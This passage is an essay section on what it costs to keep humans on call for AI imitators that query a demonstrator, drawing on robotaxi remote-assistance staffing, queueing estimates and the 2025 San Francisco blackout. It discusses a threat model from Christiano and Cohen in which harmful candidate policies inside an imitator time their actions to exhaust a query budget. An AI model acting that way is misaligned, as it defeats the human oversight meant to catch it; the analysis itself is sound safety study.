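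Some agents stop asking too early. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn requests in ordinary language into database queries. The agents could ask the user questions, but they often submitted a query while parts of the request were still ambiguous. When the researchers made an agent ask a fixed number of questions first, it recovered much of the lost performance. When the required number was two, most of the questions addressed real ambiguities. The paper still recommends that agents follow up on the important ambiguities they have already noticed rather than ask as many questions as possible.

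Results from software engineering also favour fewer, better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to prefer questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. CLARITI scored 36.8 per cent on programming tasks with incomplete instructions, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). It asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. Asking more questions often did not improve the results further, and sometimes made them worse.

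## What does it cost to keep a human on call?

Every question an imitator asks takes up the demonstrator's time. She has to understand a situation she may not have been following and then decide what to do, while the imitator and anyone who depends on it wait. She also has to stay available between questions. Cohen and colleagues' theorems limit only the number of queries, so they don't settle how much time people spend answering, waiting or staying available.

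### From one helper to a pool

In the travel-agency simulation, the imitator asked the demonstrator for help at about 1.5 per cent of steps. If each step lasted a minute, she would spend about seven minutes of an eight-hour day answering about seven questions. But if clients expect an immediate reply, she has to be at her desk all day, and her employer saves almost nothing. She could do other work and answer the questions in batches, but clients would then have to wait.

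Sharing a pool of helpers among many imitators makes this choice easier. Suppose 1,000 imitators each ask one question every ten hours, and each answer takes three minutes. With one helper per imitator, each helper would be busy 0.5 per cent of the time. Together, the imitators ask 100 questions an hour, which take 300 minutes to answer, so a shared pool would have five helpers busy on average.

Five people on duty would not be enough, because the questions arrive irregularly. In a quiet spell the helpers sit idle, and they can't use that time to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. If questions arrive at random and the answers vary in length, a standard formula from the theory of telephone queues gives these waits:

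| People on duty | Share of time busy | Questions that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Eventually all | Grows without limit |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 1 min 46 s |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 29 s |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 10 s |
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 1 s |

The average wait is the chance of having to wait, multiplied by the length of an answer and divided by the number of spare people. With six on duty, the average wait is 0.59 × 3 minutes ÷ 1, or about 1.8 minutes. With eight, it is 0.17 × 3 minutes ÷ 3, or about 10 seconds. As the load approaches capacity, the number of spare people falls towards zero and the wait grows without limit.

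Larger pools need proportionally less spare capacity. For 10,000 such imitators, 55 people could keep the average wait to about 14 seconds while busy 91 per cent of the time.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. Keeping eight people on duty therefore takes about 34 employees, or about 40 if they take as many breaks as the remote helpers at May Mobility, a robotaxi company, who work 6 hours 55 minutes of an 8-hour 15-minute day. Keeping one helper on duty for each of 1,000 imitators would take 4,200 employees, before allowing for breaks. Holidays and sickness would increase all of these numbers.

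### What robotaxi fleets report

Robotaxis are the best-documented example of such a pool. Their software is not a Bayesian imitator, and the companies don't publish the rules for when a car requests help, but the staffing problem is the same. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote helpers. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks.

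Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, but many of the cars are parked or charging, so each agent supports fewer. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. If they average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are moving at a typical moment, or about 17 per agent. Waymo also provides about 400,000 trips a week, so each trip accounts for roughly 1.8 minutes of an agent's paid time, whereas a taxi driver works for the whole trip.

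The Chinese company WeRide told investors it had 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026). Its competitor Pony AI had 20. The ratio varies widely by place, and WeRide had only three cars per operator in Saudi Arabia.

These ratios don't show how often the cars request help. If each request took 30 seconds and Waymo's agents never paused, 70 of them could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 3.5 per trip. The true figure could be anywhere below that. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a query rate for the most mature fleets in the world. In Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, the engineering professor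 Missy Cummings says the companies withhold the numbers because publishing them would show how far the cars still are from full autonomy. Waymo says the numbers are trade secrets that would help its competitors.

### The time it takes to understand

Three minutes per answer may be more than enough or far too short, depending on what the helper already knows. Drosos, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly people can give useful help with software in *Nanomentoring*. They collected 204 questions about Microsoft Word and the design program Fusion 360 from online forums, and chose short, clear ones that an expert might answer within a minute. They then showed 20 questions to each of 28 people who help others with one of these programs.

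The helpers answered 52 per cent of the time. The median answer took 53.3 seconds, and helpers spent 59 per cent of their time reading before they began to type or speak. They typically took about 28 seconds to decide they couldn't answer. Counting these failed attempts, each answer took roughly 80 seconds of helpers' time.

These figures are favourable because the researchers had chosen questions that looked quick and the helpers rated their own answers. Their median rating was "somewhat" helpful. The study still shows that being available can take far more time than answering. An earlier study that Drosos and colleagues cite found a median response time of 10.8 hours on open-source software forums.

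Many helpers wanted more context. The median helper thought that more information would have made 65 per cent of the questions significantly easier to answer quickly. One wanted the asker's design file, because pictures of it rarely showed the problem.

Answering an imitator's question can require much more context than answering a forum post. In Cohen and colleagues' theory, the demonstrator's choice may depend on the whole history. Drosos and colleagues assume a reading speed of 228 words a minute, at which a helper can read about 680 words in three minutes. At that speed, a newcomer would need 66 minutes to read 100 emails of 150 words each between a client and a sales representative.

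Reading time can cancel much of the saving from a low query rate. Let q be the share of decisions that the imitator refers to a person, r the time she needs to catch up, and τ the time the decision itself takes. Compared with a person who follows events and makes every decision herself, the helper's share of the work is

q × (r + τ) / τ

If writing an email takes five minutes and catching up for each query takes 66, then at a query rate of 1.5 per cent the human still does 21 per cent of the original labour. At 7 per cent, the saving disappears. LazyDAgger's reduction in handovers can therefore be worthwhile even though the human performs more actions, because she has to catch up only once per handover.

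A sales representative who knows the client can answer the imitator's questions quickly, but she can't be in a pool that serves every client. A stranger from the pool needs time to read the client's file first. If he answers without reading it, he is following a different policy from the representative's, and the imitator will learn that policy instead.

With pooling, the demonstrator is also no longer one person. The imitator can treat whoever is on duty as a single demonstrator with a partly random policy, but it then copies differences between helpers as if they were variation in one person's behaviour. These differences might be large in Waymo's pool. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold a Philippine driving licence, which Markey's office criticises because the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that it trains them on local American rules and reserves the most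 complex tasks for agents in the United States.

### Waiting is also an action

In the theory, nothing changes during a query, because the next observation arrives only after somebody has acted. Waymo wrote that advice reaches the car within "a matter of seconds" on average. If an answer took five seconds, a car moving at 30 miles an hour would travel about 67 metres before receiving it. Most of the delay is the time the human spends thinking. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds in each direction between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for an agent abroad.

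Waymo therefore doesn't rely on its agents to avoid collisions. The car keeps driving while it waits, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers. An Aurora truck that gets no reply is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars typically stop, or slow to a crawl, before they request help.

The Bayesian imitator has no such fallback. It does nothing while it waits, which the demonstrator may never do in the middle of a junction. The guarantee that no action becomes much more likely than under the demonstrator doesn't cover this pause. Designers would need to add a way to wait and know that it is safe in the situations where the imitator is uncertain.

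Remote driving is more sensitive to delay than remote advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Motional reports the same average lag for signals from its cars to its agents. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that says its operators may drive a car remotely. It allows this only in rare cases, as a last resort. Operators may take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and may drive it no faster than 10. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training.

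### When everyone asks at once

The table of waiting times assumes that the questions are independent. If all 1,000 imitators met the same unexpected situation and asked at once, eight people would need 6 hours 15 minutes to answer them, and the average imitator would wait about three hours. Answering every question within ten minutes would take 334 people.

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports a spike in requests, a backlog, and delays that added to the congestion.

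The city's account is harsher. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. If Waymo had about as many agents then as in February, there were 21 stalled cars for each of its agents worldwide.

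The cars' software doesn't seem to have failed. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", and said in Newsday that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as a separate case.

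Paul Christiano raised the general problem in 2021 in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where he asked whether a system can safely wait and defer, or whether all the aligned systems might stop at the same time. The danger is greatest for systems that people depend on, because the unusual conditions that make every careful system stop are likely to arise when people most need those systems to work.

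Vanessa Kosoy answered that people could leave the problem to an AI. Instead of supervising trillions of robots, they would begin with a single AI project that researched how to organise the world, and its solution would be better than any humans could devise. That project would not have to compete with other systems for human attention. But companies are already deploying thousands of machines that ask for help, without waiting for such a project.

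A company can limit the damage by running only as many cars as its helpers can support. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its helpers are in real time and takes cars out of service when too few helpers are available. This prevents a backlog only if the surge in requests builds slowly enough.

Another remedy is for imitators to share answers. Suppose 1,000 imitators copy the same demonstrator, and all are unsure whether she would treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. They give equal weight to two candidate policies, one that assigns her actual choice a probability of 0.99 and one that assigns it 0.01. If α is one in a million and every imitator updates on every answer, four answers are enough to remove the wrong policy from every top set, and the other 996 imitators don't need to ask. But a mistaken answer would also spread to every imitator. Cohen and colleagues'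 theorems cover one imitator with one history, so imitators that share answers would need a separate proof.

### Staying alert and in practice

A person who watches a machine has to stay attentive through long periods when nothing happens. An imitator that asks for help spares her this, and both Waymo and Tesla say their helpers respond to requests instead of watching the cars. But when a question arrives, she doesn't know what has been happening.

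The demonstrator may also be out of practice. If she has one imitator that asks once every ten hours, she gets less than one question per eight-hour shift on average. If eight people share the questions of 1,000 such imitators, each answers 12 or 13 an hour. Pooling keeps people in practice at answering, though they may still never have seen a particular kind of emergency.

The companies manage attention in different ways. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. Tesla uses software to look for signs of inattention. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, partly on replays of real events, and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. The letters describe these rules but give no error rates, so they can't show which approach keeps people most reliable.

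Human helpers sometimes make serious mistakes. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this car followed it. A Bayesian imitator wouldn't try to reject such advice, because the theory defines whatever the demonstrator does as correct.

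Some systems, including Motional's and May Mobility's cars, make answering easier by proposing an action for the helper to approve. But a person who has approved 200 proposals in a row may approve the next one out of habit. If an imitator proposed actions, its guesses would also influence the answers it learns from, making an approval weaker evidence of what the demonstrator would have done unprompted.

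Loss of skill has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a sales representative who seldom wrote to her clients began to quote wrong prices, and the imitator learned the errors. Her employer could prevent this by having her handle a random 5 per cent of the emails. That is more than three times the 1.5 per cent that the imitator would have asked about, but it would keep her in practice and also reveal mistakes that all the imitator's candidate policies share.

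### The price of waiting for a person

A company that keeps a human on call competes with companies that don't. How far it falls behind depends on how fast the system works. Let q again be the query rate, d the delay per query and τ the time per step. Compared with a system that never asks, a task takes longer by a factor of

1 + q × d / τ

If the system writes one email every ten minutes, asks the human about 1.5 per cent of them and waits three minutes for each answer, the waiting multiplies the total time by 1.0045, which no client would notice. For a software agent that acts every two seconds, the same query rate and delay multiply the total time by 2.35. If the agent becomes ten times faster, that factor rises to 14.5. The query rate would have to fall tenfold to keep it at 2.35.

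The demand for people also grows. At two seconds per step, such an agent spends 57 per cent of its time waiting for answers, so 1,000 agents would keep about 570 people busy. The pool of eight was enough only because each imitator asked once in ten hours, which would be once in 18,000 steps for this agent.

An agent can recover some of the time it loses waiting for an answer by working on something else. Drosos and colleagues cite research showing that people waiting for an expert switch to another task. The expert still has to answer just as many questions, though. In the earlier software-engineering experiment, GPT-5 asked about two more questions per task than CLARITI, so a user who took an hour to notice each question would have delayed GPT-5 by about two more hours per task.

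Keeping many candidate models also takes more computation, because the imitator has to run every policy in its top set at every step to check whether they disagree. With an α of 0.001, that can take up to a thousand times the computation of a single model. Engineers who use an ensemble of five networks need about five times the computation of a single network.

Running extra models to detect uncertainty can easily cost more than the human helpers. Suppose that a model costs $1 an hour to run and a helper costs $30 an hour. Eight helpers shared among 1,000 imitators cost 24 cents per imitator per hour, while four extra models for each imitator cost $4. The helpers cost less as questions become rarer, but the cost of the extra models stays the same. A single network that estimates its own ignorance, like Johnson and colleagues' pair-trained network, would avoid most of this expense, but it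 would lack the imitator's guarantees.

### Will rivals stop asking?

The argument that keeping a human on call is affordable depends on query rates falling. Waymo says that improvements to its software have materially reduced the number of requests per mile, and it expects this to continue. WeRide's fourfold increase in cars per operator also suggests that query rates are falling. Motional says that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but that only about 6 per cent do now, after improvements to lane changing and avoidance. It also uses plans that humans have reviewed as training data, much as an imitator learns from its queries.

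The figures are less conclusive than they seem. Motional reports shares rather than rates, so its total number of requests could have risen. Waymo gives no numbers for its decline. If the fleet grows as fast as the rate of requests falls, the bill won't shrink. If the easy questions disappear first, the remaining ones will take longer to answer. Elektroniktidningen reports that no robotaxi business was profitable in 2026, so nobody has yet shown that a fleet with humans on call can cover its costs.

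All seven companies keep humans on call despite the expense and the pressure of competition, probably because a stranded car is visible to everyone and somebody has to rescue it. A software agent that guesses wrongly may leave no visible evidence, so its developer would have less reason to pay for help.

A company can also keep its helpers and ask them fewer questions. After the blackout, Waymo wrote that it had set up its confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now refining them to match its scale. It is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the extra information improves the cars' judgement, fewer questions are justified. But raising the threshold for asking would also reduce the questions, without improving the cars' judgement. An outsider who saw the cars asking less often could not tell which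 change the company had made.

A fixed budget for questions creates a similar temptation. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano supposed that the designers will pay for only a billion queries and face a billion competent harmful candidates. If each candidate picks a different moment to act, he argued, the designers should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen replied that no candidate has a reason to go first, because using up the budget would help only those that waited. His reply depends on the designers paying for answers as long as any candidate might be waiting.

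Regulation could remove the advantage of cutting back on human helpers. Senator Markey asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate the industry's remote helpers, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and his office notes that no federal standards govern them. A rule about staff numbers, licences or response times would be fairly easy to enforce, but it would not determine how uncertain a machine has to be before it asks for help. A company under pressure to cut costs could raise that threshold without dismissing any helpers.
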